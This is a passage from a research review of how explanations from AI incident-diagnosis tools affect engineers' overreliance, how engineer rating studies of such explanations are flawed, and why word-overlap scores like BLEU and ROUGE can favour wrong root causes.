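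When explanations do raise accuracy, it may be only because they persuade people to follow the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments and finds several in which people did better with explanations, but the model was much better than the people. In other experiments, people working with the model did better than either the person or the model alone, as did most of the Siemens workers with heatmaps.

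As diagnostic tools improve, it matters more whether an explanation helps engineers catch mistakes or only makes them agree with the tool. If a tool finds the cause more often than the engineer does, any explanation that makes engineers follow the tool more often will raise the average accuracy of their decisions, even if the explanation is nonsense. That is a poor reason to add explanations, because letting the tool act without approval would have the same effect and save the reading time. Explanations justify keeping an engineer in the decision only if they help the engineer catch the tool's mistakes.

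### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that many earlier experiments failed to show a benefit from explanations because using them was too much work. In one task, people answered questions about a passage of text, and checking the model's written explanation took about as much work as answering the question themselves. In another, they estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation listed the calories of each ingredient, and checking the list took roughly as much effort as making an estimate.

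One theory treats overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the model's answer or accept it without checking. People weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong 20% of the time, and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 30 minutes. Accepting every diagnosis wastes an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes per incident. If checking a diagnosis takes 15 minutes, an engineer who only wants to save time will accept it without checking. If the explanation includes a query that shows within one minute whether the diagnosis is right, the same engineer will run it.

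More generally, checking saves time if *c* < *p* × *L*, where *c* is the time a check takes, *p* is the chance that the tool is wrong and *L* is the time lost to a wrong answer. This assumes that a check catches every mistake. A drawback of more accurate tools is that they give engineers less reason to make slow checks. If the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, the longest check worth making falls from 6 minutes to 90 seconds, even though a mistake still wastes 30 minutes.

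Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five experiments with 731 people, who had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, where solving them alone took more effort, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had explanations. Explanations that were easier to understand had a larger effect. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

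These results show that overreliance is not inevitable. Mazes are a favourable case, though, because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. Some diagnoses, such as an expired certificate, are as easy to check, but others are not. In the shop incident with the refused connections, an engineer could quickly confirm that the inventory service was refusing them, but not the reason.

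The theory fits the Siemens results well, because the heatmap let people compare one patch instead of searching the whole board. It also fits the X-ray results, where the explanation didn't make the answer much easier to verify. But nobody measured how much effort checking took in those experiments, so the results are only suggestive evidence for the theory.

A fact-checking experiment comes closer to an engineer's situation, because participants could look at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with a model's verdict on whether each claim was true and its level of certainty. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. All three groups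 could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

How often people used the verdicts did not differ to a statistically significant degree, but how many people opened all the evidence did. People with explanations read less of the evidence and made about the same decisions. They seem to have used the explanations to save reading rather than to catch more mistakes. That could still be an improvement for an engineer on call, but the experiment doesn't show that people finished sooner.

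The theory can account for these results because the documents were a click away, so the explanations could not make checking much easier. But that easy access also makes the experiment a weak test of the theory. And because every group had the evidence, the experiment can't show whether evidence works better than a written explanation. A stronger test would vary the effort needed to reach the documents. If the theory is right, explanations should reduce overreliance more when people would otherwise have to search for the evidence themselves.

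The experiment does show that where evidence is placed matters. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this experiment, 64% opened both documents for every claim. But people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts, so making evidence easy to open did not ensure that they interpreted it correctly.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, suggests a similar idea. AI helped doctors find more cancers and precancerous growths in randomised trials where the system marked a place to look, which a doctor can inspect quickly. The review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning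 as making one, so the physicians couldn't easily tell when to accept the model's advice. The trial did not test this suggestion, and the model is now old, but engineers face the same difficulty when they check a root cause analysis written in prose.

### Bare predictions can mislead too

People follow wrong predictions even when these come with no explanation. Psychologists call the general tendency to favour a machine's suggestions automation bias. So even if written explanations make wrong answers more convincing, leaving them out would not prevent all of these mistakes.

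The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

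| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

However, this did not test predictions entirely on their own. Image captions in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, show that the system displayed its results with a heatmap that could be switched off. The accuracy figures also compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with having no suggestion, so some of the gap could come from differences between the mammograms.

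Several of the same researchers ran a study that did include suggestions without explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) randomly divided radiologists into groups that could see the AI's suggestion alone, the suggestion with a heatmap, or the suggestion with a heatmap and a chart of the factors behind the suggestion. The number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Across the whole study, which also tested whether videos about AI changed people's attitudes, radiologists were right 78% of the time after correct suggestions and 28% of the time after wrong ones.

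This study found no evidence that the explanations caused the problem or solved it, but with only 92 radiologists in seven groups, it could have missed a moderate effect. The radiologists also opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they had it.

To measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does, researchers need to know how people perform without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, with and without marks from an AI system. When the system had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

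A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the system missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An engineer could similarly treat a monitor that raises no alert as proof that a service is healthy.

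How much people rely on a prediction alone also depends on how well the system has done recently. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 patients from written symptoms. For each patient, the doctors first gave their own diagnosis, then saw the AI system's diagnosis with a confidence score and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system.

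In cases where doctors had first disagreed with the system, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when trust was high, compared with 8% when trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

These differences suggest that explanations could be more useful at some times than at others. In further experiments, doctors who always saw an explanation supporting the system's diagnosis made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Doctors who saw it only when their trust was low did better. When trust was high, showing reasons why the system might be wrong helped. In a similar task with science questions, making people pause for ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

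This method would be hard to use in an on-call tool because it relies on people reporting their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict trust accurately from behaviour alone. Engineers may also not learn the true cause of an incident until days later, so they can trust the tool too much or too little for longer. The pause would be easier to add, and ten seconds is a short delay before an action that is hard to reverse.

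### How far the results apply to engineers on call

No known controlled trial has given on-call engineers the same diagnoses with and without explanations. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for the Kubernetes hosting platform and includes interviews with six on-call engineers, but it has no comparison group that worked without the explanations.

The nearest experiment on repairing faults involved a simulated household robot. In *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020), 45 people without special training watched videos of the robot failing to fetch an object. They had to identify the failed action and choose a solution. One group got no explanation. Another learned only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not detect the object. A third also learned why, for example that something was hiding the object from view.

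People who learned the cause chose the right solution significantly more often than either of the other groups. This supports the idea that engineers often need more than the name of a failed component to choose a repair, as with the refused connections in the shop incident.

Das and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves to match the faults, so every explanation was correct. Their experiment shows the benefit of a correct explanation but not the harm of a wrong one. The X-ray experiments show more about that harm, but participants in them judged images rather than repairing anything.

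Several differences between these tasks and an outage should make engineers less prone to overreliance. They can query the logs, and the stakes are high, which encouraged more checking in the maze experiments. If they undo a release and the service stays down, they also learn quickly that something is wrong with the diagnosis. Engineers who know the service well may also be harder to mislead, as the very experienced radiologists were.

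Other differences have the opposite effect. Each minute spent checking prolongs the outage, and the evidence may be spread over several systems. The engineer may also be new to the service or have just woken up. The effect sizes from the medical experiments therefore don't transfer to incident response, particularly since several of those experiments used far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make.

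The tool's accuracy also affects whether a more persuasive explanation does more good than harm. In Senoner and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw the heatmap accepted 9.7 percentage points more of the correct predictions and 6.9 points more of the wrong ones. If an explanation had the same effect on engineers using a detector whose alerts are right 25% of the time, they would act on about two more real alerts and five more false alarms per 100 alerts. With a tool that is right 87% of the time, they would accept about eight more correct diagnoses and only one more wrong one per 100. These numbers are only an illustration, because real engineers would learn to distrust the first detector.

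A trial could replay past incidents to engineers and randomly show each diagnosis alone, with a written explanation, with links to the relevant queries, or with both. It should record how long engineers take to make the correct repair and how many wrong repairs they make. Some diagnoses should be wrong but supported by true facts, because these misled the clinicians most.

Such a trial would need many participants. If the tool is right 87% of the time, an engineer who works through 20 incidents will see only two or three wrong diagnoses, spread across four conditions. Researchers could add more mistakes to get results faster, but the engineers would then probably notice that the tool was unreliable and check it more carefully than they would at work.

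## How do engineers rate explanations, and what do the ratings measure?

A trial like that would take many engineers and many hours, so most developers of operations tools instead show engineers some of the tool's output and ask them to score it, usually from 1 to 5, for qualities such as usefulness and readability. These scores are opinions about the text and may not match how well the engineers would handle an incident with that text on the screen. How far the two differ depends on what the engineers already know and which outputs the researchers chose to show.

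### Scores from the engineers who resolved the incident

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the earliest rating studies in incident response. It evaluated a Microsoft system that suggests causes and fixes from an incident's title and summary. The researchers chose 50 incidents from the previous two months and contacted the engineers who had resolved them. Twenty-five agreed to interviews of 20 to 30 minutes.

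The researchers wanted incident owners, the engineers who had resolved the incidents, to judge the suggestions because even an expert finds it hard to judge a suggestion about an incident that someone else resolved. The incidents had to be recent because some owners could not clearly remember one from two months earlier. Automatic text-similarity scores were also available, but they had not reflected how generic some suggestions were.

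Each owner judged suggestions from six models. Four belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 family and offered five suggestions each, from which the owner picked the best or answered "none". Two older and much smaller models, RoBERTa and CodeBERT, offered only one. The owner then gave two scores. Correctness meant how helpful and relevant the suggestion was compared with the real cause. Readability meant how grammatical, meaningful and easy to understand it was, and the definition adds that a readable text doesn't need to be correct. These are the scores for suggested root causes, with medians in brackets:

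| Model | Suggestions offered | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.56 (1) | 3.56 (5) |
| CodeBERT | 1 | 1.72 (1) | 3.68 (5) |
| Curie | 5 | 2.40 (2) | 3.08 (4) |
| Codex | 5 | 2.40 (2) | 3.52 (4) |
| Davinci | 5 | 2.88 (3) | 3.56 (5) |
| Code-davinci-002 | 5 | 2.56 (2) | 3.80 (4) |

RoBERTa and Davinci have identical readability scores, although the owners found Davinci's suggestions much more correct. RoBERTa's suggestions were probably easy to read because they were so vague. It produced only 160 different root causes for 2,621 test incidents. A sentence such as "There is a bug in the code" is clear, but it doesn't help engineers because it fits almost any incident.

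Owners also disagreed sharply about RoBERTa's readability, which the average of 3.56 doesn't show. The 25 scores add up to 89. Since the median was 5, at least 13 owners gave the top score of 5, so the other 12 gave an average of 2 at most. The disagreement may come from the definition of readability, which covers both grammar and meaning. One owner could reasonably give a vague but well-written sentence a 5, and another could give it a 2.

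The correctness scores make the GPT-3 models look better than they are because the owners chose the best of five suggestions and already knew the answer. If each suggestion independently had a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the five was right would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An owner who knows the cause will spot the right one immediately, but an engineer in the middle of the outage would have to investigate to choose among five plausible sentences.

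Ahmed and colleagues offered several suggestions because they had found that lower-ranked ones were often valuable, and they stopped at five because ten would be too many to read. They also took each owner's highest score across all four GPT-3 models, and these scores averaged 3.52 for causes and 4.04 for fixes. So there was often a good idea among up to 20 suggestions, but an engineer on call would still have to find it.

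Knowing the cause of an incident also changes how engineers judge whether a suggestion is helpful. In one incident, a customer crashed the network by sending very large amounts of data at a high rate. A model suggested that payloads above the size limit had crashed the ledger service. Someone who knows what happened can see that this is close, but someone who doesn't has only a bare prediction, a named cause with no evidence for it. The owners' scores therefore measure how close a suggestion came to the known cause, not how much time it would have saved.

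At the end of the interview, owners rated the overall usefulness of language models for resolving incidents. Ahmed and colleagues report that more than 70% gave a 3 or higher, but their published counts add up to 27 responses, and they mention only 25 owners. The averages in the table above fit 25 scores, so the discrepancy seems to affect only the overall question. Of the 27 responses, 19 (70.4%) were 3 or higher. Depending on which two don't belong, the true share could be from 68% to 76%. The average of all 27 is 3.11, close to the middle of the scale.

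The owners' comments were more informative than this average. One owner was impressed that a model had found a cause that the engineers had found only in the post-incident review. Another worried that a wrong suggestion would prolong an investigation, but the interviews could not test this because the investigations were already over. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical significance and that some owners doubted the models would handle rare incidents well.

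### Scores for explanations of correct answers

The rating study of LogPrompt excluded wrong answers, whereas owners in the Microsoft interviews had at least seen many wrong suggestions. Liu and colleagues recruited six practitioners with more than ten years' experience, none of whom had co-written the paper. Each independently scored the same 200 outputs without knowing where the explanations came from.

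Half of the outputs came from anomaly detection, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal log lines. The other half came from log parsing, which separates the fixed wording of a log line from the values that change, and explains what each value is. The practitioners scored usefulness and readability from 1 to 5, with a written description of each level. For anomaly detection, the levels of usefulness were:

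| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "No justification on the anomaly beyond a simple prediction label" |
| 2 | A justification that is "irrelevant, or logically inconsistent with the facts" |
| 3 | One that supports the prediction "but may lack clarity and details" |
| 4 | A specific, accurate and relevant one that helps to eliminate false alarms |
| 5 | A detailed and clear one that helps significantly to rule out false alarms and find the root cause |

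Usefulness averaged 4.23 for log parsing and 4.30 for anomaly detection, and readability averaged 4.60 and 4.54. The paper's abstract combines all four figures into a single score of 4.42, which is only slightly higher than the 4.27 average for usefulness alone. Combining scores would make a large difference in the Microsoft interviews, where RoBERTa scored 1.56 for correctness and 3.56 for readability, which would average 2.56.

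Liu and colleagues also report the share of outputs that each practitioner scored "higher than four", which must mean four or higher. One practitioner scored 100% of the parsing explanations "higher than four" for readability, with an average of 4.41. If every score had been above 4 on the five-point scale, the average would have been 5. On the corrected reading, 84.5% of the anomaly explanations scored at least 4 for usefulness, with a range of 73% to 94% across practitioners.

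Liu and colleagues left out wrong predictions because they had already measured LogPrompt's accuracy and wanted to judge the explanations separately. But the result applies only when the prediction is right, and an engineer on call doesn't know in advance whether it is.

It is hard to estimate how many wrong answers a random sample would have included. LogPrompt's low precision scores, 0.249 and 0.290, don't provide a reliable estimate because they cover sessions rather than single log lines, and the rated explanations came from a simpler prompt.

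The simpler prompt's scores for individual message types give a rough idea of how many wrong answers the practitioners could have rated. Its F1 on the Spirit logs was only 0.096. F1 is never lower than the smaller of precision and recall, so over 90% of the alerts were false, or the model missed over 90% of the problems, or both. Some of these apparent errors came from faulty labels, but there were clearly many wrong answers.

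Levels 4 and 5 of the scale are for explanations that help engineers recognise false alarms, but the practitioners saw only explanations of true alerts and of lines that the model had rightly called normal. They had to imagine how useful such explanations would be when the model was wrong. Their scores would be the same even if LogPrompt explained its false alarms as convincingly as its true alerts.

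The scale also can't show whether an explanation is better than a bare prediction, because a bare prediction scores 1 by definition, even if an engineer could act on the label alone. A justification that contradicts the facts scores 2, so a misleading explanation scores higher than none. The clinicians who judged X-rays did worse with written explanations of wrong suggestions than with heatmaps, which suggests the bottom two levels may be in the wrong order.

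Six people scored the same outputs, which could have shown how far experienced engineers agree, but Liu and colleagues don't report this. Similar average scores wouldn't establish that the engineers agreed on individual explanations. If two engineers each give a 4 to half of the explanations and a 5 to the other half, both average 4.5, whether they prefer the same half or opposite halves.

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between raters on the same item and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

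The ratings were more useful for finding weak explanations. Liu and colleagues examined the outputs with an average rating below 4 (their percentages are consistent with a total of 37). In 46% of these, the model lacked knowledge of the system. For example, it explained "sym 33" as an object named "sym 33". In another 41%, the log line contained too little text to interpret, such as a row of register values. A developer can act on these findings, for instance by giving the model the system's manual.

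Liu and colleagues warn that their study's sample is too small for the scores to reach statistical significance, and that ten years' experience may not qualify someone to judge whether an explanation is useful.

### How later studies reused the scales

*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), a second Microsoft study, uses the definitions of correctness and readability from the owner interviews. GPT-4 received descriptions of similar past incidents and suggested a cause for a new one. Eighteen owners scored suggestions for 28 incidents. GPT-4's suggestions averaged 4.72 for readability but only 2.47 for correctness. An older GPT-3 model trained on Microsoft's incidents scored 4.34 and 1.72.

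Readability was thus already close to its maximum with the older model. The same is likely true of any current language model, since they all write fluently. A readability score can still catch unexplained acronyms or clumsy formatting, but it no longer helps much to distinguish good tools from bad ones.

Most of the lowest correctness scores came from incidents caused by other incidents. One owner commented that a failing dependency "shouldn't be treated as a normal case" for the affected service. When Zhang and colleagues excluded such incidents, the average rose to 2.95. But an engineer on call can't exclude them, and choosing what to leave out after seeing the scores tends to make a tool look better than it is.

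Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from LogPrompt's, also copied LogPrompt's scales in *Large Language Models can Deliver Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Anomaly Detection*. They used GPT-4 to find and explain anomalies in metrics such as response times, and five engineers scored explanations from two prompts. The ordinary prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and the new one added rules and definitions from experts. Usefulness averaged 3.58 with the ordinary prompt and 4.06 with the new one.

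This team corrected the order of the lowest two levels, so an explanation that doesn't match the data scores 1, below one that merely restates the rules. But they measured readability on a three-point scale and counted a 2 as satisfactory. Their 97% for readability therefore means only that engineers rarely chose the lowest score, which is for text that is hard to understand.

Ratings are more reliable for choosing between two kinds of explanation than for deciding whether either is good enough, so including a second prompt made them much easier to interpret. The most generous engineer gave the new prompt an average of 4.45 for usefulness, and the strictest gave it 3.75. That gap of 0.70 is larger than the 0.48 gap between the prompts, so the new prompt's overall average of 4.06 could easily have been 3.8 or 4.4 with different engineers. But all five engineers scored the new prompt higher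 than the ordinary one.

Both studies also contain reporting errors. Zhang and colleagues state that 58.3% of the remaining scores were "greater than 3" and 12.5% were 1. The average would then be at least 3.04, not 2.95, so they must have included scores of exactly 3 in the 58.3%. Their published averages are consistent with 32 ratings but not with 28. The percentages in the other study fit 97 cases, although the text reports 100. None of these errors overturns a result, but in samples this small, a few missing or extra scores can noticeably shift an average.

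### Ratings of right and wrong answers

Leaving out wrong predictions matters partly because people rate explanations of wrong predictions differently from explanations of correct ones. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to check a model that reads handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script in which they had no expertise. The model was wrong about half of the 36 images. The researchers explained each prediction with three examples of the digit the model had chosen.

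One group saw the examples most similar to the image. The other saw typical examples of the predicted digit, chosen so that a wrong prediction would stand out. Participants said how much they agreed with each prediction and rated how helpful the explanation was from 1 to 5.

| | Similar examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Predictions misjudged | 21% | 17% |
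| Time per image | 15.68 s | 12.93 s |
| Helpfulness when the prediction was wrong | 3.27 | 3.11 |

Helpfulness ratings averaged between 4.33 and 4.42 when the prediction was right. A study that showed only correct predictions would therefore have had an average rating more than a point higher than one that showed only wrong predictions.

The typical examples helped people make better decisions in less time, but people did not rate them as more helpful, and trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly either. If Ford and Keane had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that the two methods were equally good.

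They suggest that explanations of correct predictions are easier to understand and confirm. People may also call an explanation helpful when it makes them comfortable agreeing with the prediction, and unhelpful when it leaves them in doubt, even if the doubt is justified. Similarly, the clinicians in the X-ray experiment liked written explanations best, although these misled them most. Neither group consisted of engineers, but there is no obvious reason why engineers would respond differently.

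Among studies of software failures, *KernelDiag* (2026) has the most useful figures on this question. It describes a system that explains crashes of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each of 279 real crashes, the system ranks the functions that might contain the fault, then explains how the top-ranked one could have caused the crash. Three people with over three years' experience of kernel testing, none of them authors, scored the explanations, including those for wrong diagnoses.

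The system ranked the faulty function first in 93 crashes. In another 103, it ranked the wrong function first but had the right one elsewhere in its top ten. The scores for those 103 follow from the published averages:

| | Right function first | Wrong function first |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the official fix | 4.81 | 1.99 |
| Usefulness | 4.97 | 3.33 |
| Clarity | 4.55 | 3.92 |

When the diagnosis was wrong, explanations scored almost three points lower on consistency with the fix, but only about 0.6 points lower on clarity. An engineer who judged correctness by clarity would therefore often be wrong.

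The usefulness score of 3.33 is harder to interpret. Some wrong diagnoses may have been useful, for instance because they named a function that passed the fault on, which pointed towards the right part of the code. The raters may also have given credit for specific, confident advice that would not have fixed anything. They could compare each diagnosis with the official fix, which an engineer debugging the crash doesn't have. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test whether engineers given a wrong diagnosis find the fault faster than engineers given none.

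### Has practice improved?

*KernelDiag* also reports how closely its raters agreed, which the earlier studies of operations tools did not. All three raters scored the same 60 crashes and divided the other 219 among themselves, so each scored 133 explanations instead of 279. Krippendorff's alpha on the shared crashes was 0.75 for consistency, 0.84 for usefulness and 0.76 for clarity. The raters were briefed on the scale beforehand, which probably improved their agreement.

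Agreement between raters is also easier to detect when the explanations include both right and wrong diagnoses. If nearly every explanation deserves a 4 or a 5, the explanations differ little in quality, and small differences in raters' taste can account for most of the variation in scores.

*LogSemFuse* (2026), which describes a system for detecting anomalies in logs, makes a better comparison than LogPrompt does. Fourteen participants scored the explanations that LogSemFuse and the language model GPT-4o-mini gave for the same ten log sessions. The researchers removed the systems' names and varied the order between participants. LogSemFuse averaged 4.13 for overall quality and GPT-4o-mini averaged 3.06, a statistically significant difference.

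All ten sessions were anomalous, however, so the participants never had to recognise a false alarm. Nine of the 14 participants were doctoral students, and five of the 14 had less than a year's experience of analysing logs. Such a group can judge whether an explanation is clear and coherent, but its scores for "technical soundness" are harder to trust, because someone who doesn't know the system may accept a wrong explanation that sounds right.

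Similar doubts apply to software developers' ratings of correctness. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers assessed explanations of why automated builds and tests of code had failed. Over 80% agreed that the explanations were accurate and logical, and 80.3% agreed that they were helpful (50% fully and 30.3% partly). Partial agreement might mean that an explanation was right but too long, or that it identified the wrong line of code, and these problems would affect a repair very differently.

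More specific questions can reduce this ambiguity. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people assessed 24 explanations of software failures, marking each one pass or fail on separate criteria. They agreed well on the criteria about causes and actions but much less on whether an explanation was brief enough. How brief an explanation should be depends on the reader, so two people can disagree without either being wrong, and an average brevity score is a poor guide to what a particular engineer will want.

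*A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes personal preferences from expert grading against fixed categories. One grading scheme it describes labels root-cause reports as precise, imprecise, invented, badly reasoned, or based on faulty retrieval of information. Two reports might both score 2 for usefulness, one because it cites a log line that doesn't exist and the other because it misinterprets a real one. An expert using the scheme would label the first invented and the second badly reasoned, so developers would know what to repair.

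Researchers have begun to improve their studies by including wrong outputs, measuring agreement, hiding the names of systems and asking narrower questions, but usually not all in the same study. *KernelDiag* and *LogSemFuse* measured only opinions, so neither shows whether its explanations would change what an engineer does.

### A better protocol

A sound rating study would start with a random sample of the tool's real output, including wrong diagnoses and false alarms. Researchers should report scores for right and wrong outputs separately, because an overall average can hide low scores for the wrong ones. Suppose a tool is right 87% of the time, and its right and wrong diagnoses get the same usefulness ratings as in *KernelDiag*, 4.97 and 3.33. The overall average would be 0.87 × 4.97 + 0.13 × 3.33, or 4.76. That average looks excellent, but it would be almost the same if the explanations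 of wrong diagnoses were much worse.

If wrong outputs are rare, researchers can include more of them in a study and then weight the results to match the tool's real accuracy. The difference between the scores for right and wrong outputs is more informative than either score alone. If engineers rate both equally highly, the explanations are not helping them tell the two apart.

People who know the true cause should grade correctness, as the incident owners did at Microsoft. Engineers who don't know it should rate usefulness, because they are in the same position as someone on call. They should see only the records that were available when the incident began. Researchers can then reveal the cause and ask them to rescore the explanations. A large drop in the scores for wrong diagnoses would show that much of the first score came from plausibility.

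Raters can sometimes identify a system from the format of its output, even when its name is hidden. In the Microsoft interviews, an owner could distinguish the small models from the GPT-3 models because the small ones offered a single suggestion. A fair comparison needs the same number of suggestions from each system, in the same layout and in random order. It should also include the prediction without an explanation among the options, instead of giving it the lowest score in advance.

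At least two engineers should rate the same part of the sample so that researchers can measure their agreement. Researchers should report the number of ratings and the count for each score along with the average. With those counts, readers would have seen the split over RoBERTa's readability immediately, and phrases such as "higher than four" would not have confused them. Researchers should also report correctness, usefulness and readability separately, since a model can improve on one without improving on the others.

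Most importantly, engineers should make a decision before they rate an explanation. They could accept or reject the diagnosis, choose what to check next, or choose a repair, while the researchers record how long they take. This adds little work and shows whether the explanations engineers like also help them.

In LogPrompt, six practitioners each made 200 assessments, for a total of 1,200. With the same number of assessments, researchers could test 100 right and 100 wrong diagnoses, showing each one to three engineers with its explanation and to the other three without it. That would give 300 decisions for each combination of right or wrong diagnosis and explanation or no explanation. At best, this test could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between how often engineers accept wrong diagnoses with and without explanations. The smallest detectable difference would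 actually be larger, because decisions by the same engineer tend to be alike. It would therefore be better to recruit 30 engineers for 40 diagnoses each than six for 200 each.

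## Can automatic scores replace the engineers' ratings?

Ratings take a lot of engineers' time, and the engineers who resolved an incident, who are best able to judge its diagnosis, soon forget the details. Ahmed and colleagues had 2,621 test incidents. Interviews about all of them, at 20 to 30 minutes each, would take roughly 870 to 1,310 hours, and the developers would need new interviews whenever they changed the model.

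Researchers often score diagnoses automatically. Some use software to compare the wording of a diagnosis with the reference, the cause engineers recorded after the incident. Others use a language-model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

### Counting shared words

The most common wording scores are BLEU, which comes from research on translation, and ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries.

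BLEU-4 calculates the share of single words in the suggested cause that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, reduced if the suggestion is shorter than the reference.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If the series has *L* words, and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the F1 score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

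Suppose the true cause is "file upload failed due to a load balancer change". A load balancer distributes incoming requests among servers. The reference has nine words, and three suggestions score as follows:

| Suggested cause | Correct? | Longest shared series | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "file upload failed due to a database error" | No | 6 words | 12/17 = 0.71 | 0.60 |
| "a load balancer change made file upload fail" | Yes | 4 words | 8/17 = 0.47 | 0.36 |
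| "a traffic routing setting was altered" | Roughly | 1 word | 2/15 = 0.13 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores highest on both measures, although it would send an engineer to the database. The roughly correct answer would send them to the right part of the system, but it shares only the word "a" with the reference.

### Wording scores and engineers' judgements

Ahmed and colleagues compared three wording scores with the owners' ratings for correctness and readability. The correlations ranged from −0.42 to +0.62, where a positive correlation means that suggestions with higher wording scores tended to get higher ratings. With only 25 incidents, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations beyond about 0.4 in either direction. The wording scores may therefore have had some value where the correlations were highest, but Ahmed and colleagues conclude that they need more cases to be sure.

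The scores also ranked the models badly. RoBERTa, the small model that kept repeating the same 160 root causes, had a ROUGE-L score of 12.83 out of 100, higher than the first suggestion from any GPT-3 model. Davinci, whose root causes the owners rated most correct, had the lowest score, 8.53. The owners had rated only the best of Davinci's five suggestions, but Davinci also came last among the four GPT-3 models when the researchers used the highest ROUGE-L score among each model's five suggestions.

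CodeBERT, another small model, produced only two different suggested fixes for 1,780 incidents, yet it had a higher BLEU-4 score than three of the four GPT-3 models. The small models produced sentences such as "fix deployed to all regions", which resemble many real incident reports but don't specify what an engineer should fix.

Ahmed and colleagues still consider these scores useful for comparing versions of a model. For example, training Code-davinci-002 on Microsoft's incidents raised its BLEU-4 score for root causes from 1.35 to 4.24. Some of that gain may reflect better diagnoses, but a model trained on a company's reports also learns their usual phrasing, which raises the score even when the diagnoses are no better.

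### Why repeating the symptom scores well

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) explains how a wrong diagnosis can score highly. Engineers often record a cause as "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the fault. The incident summary already describes A, so a model can copy it and guess B. The engineer reading the diagnosis already knows A and needs to know B.

The file-upload example above simplifies one of their cases. In July 2022, Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, but a model attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored highly because it shared terms such as "file upload" and "users" with the reference.

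Scoring only the words after "due to" would not solve the problem. In the worked example, "a database error" would get a ROUGE-L F1 of 2/7, or 0.29, against "a load balancer change", while the roughly correct answer about traffic routing would get only 2/10, or 0.20.

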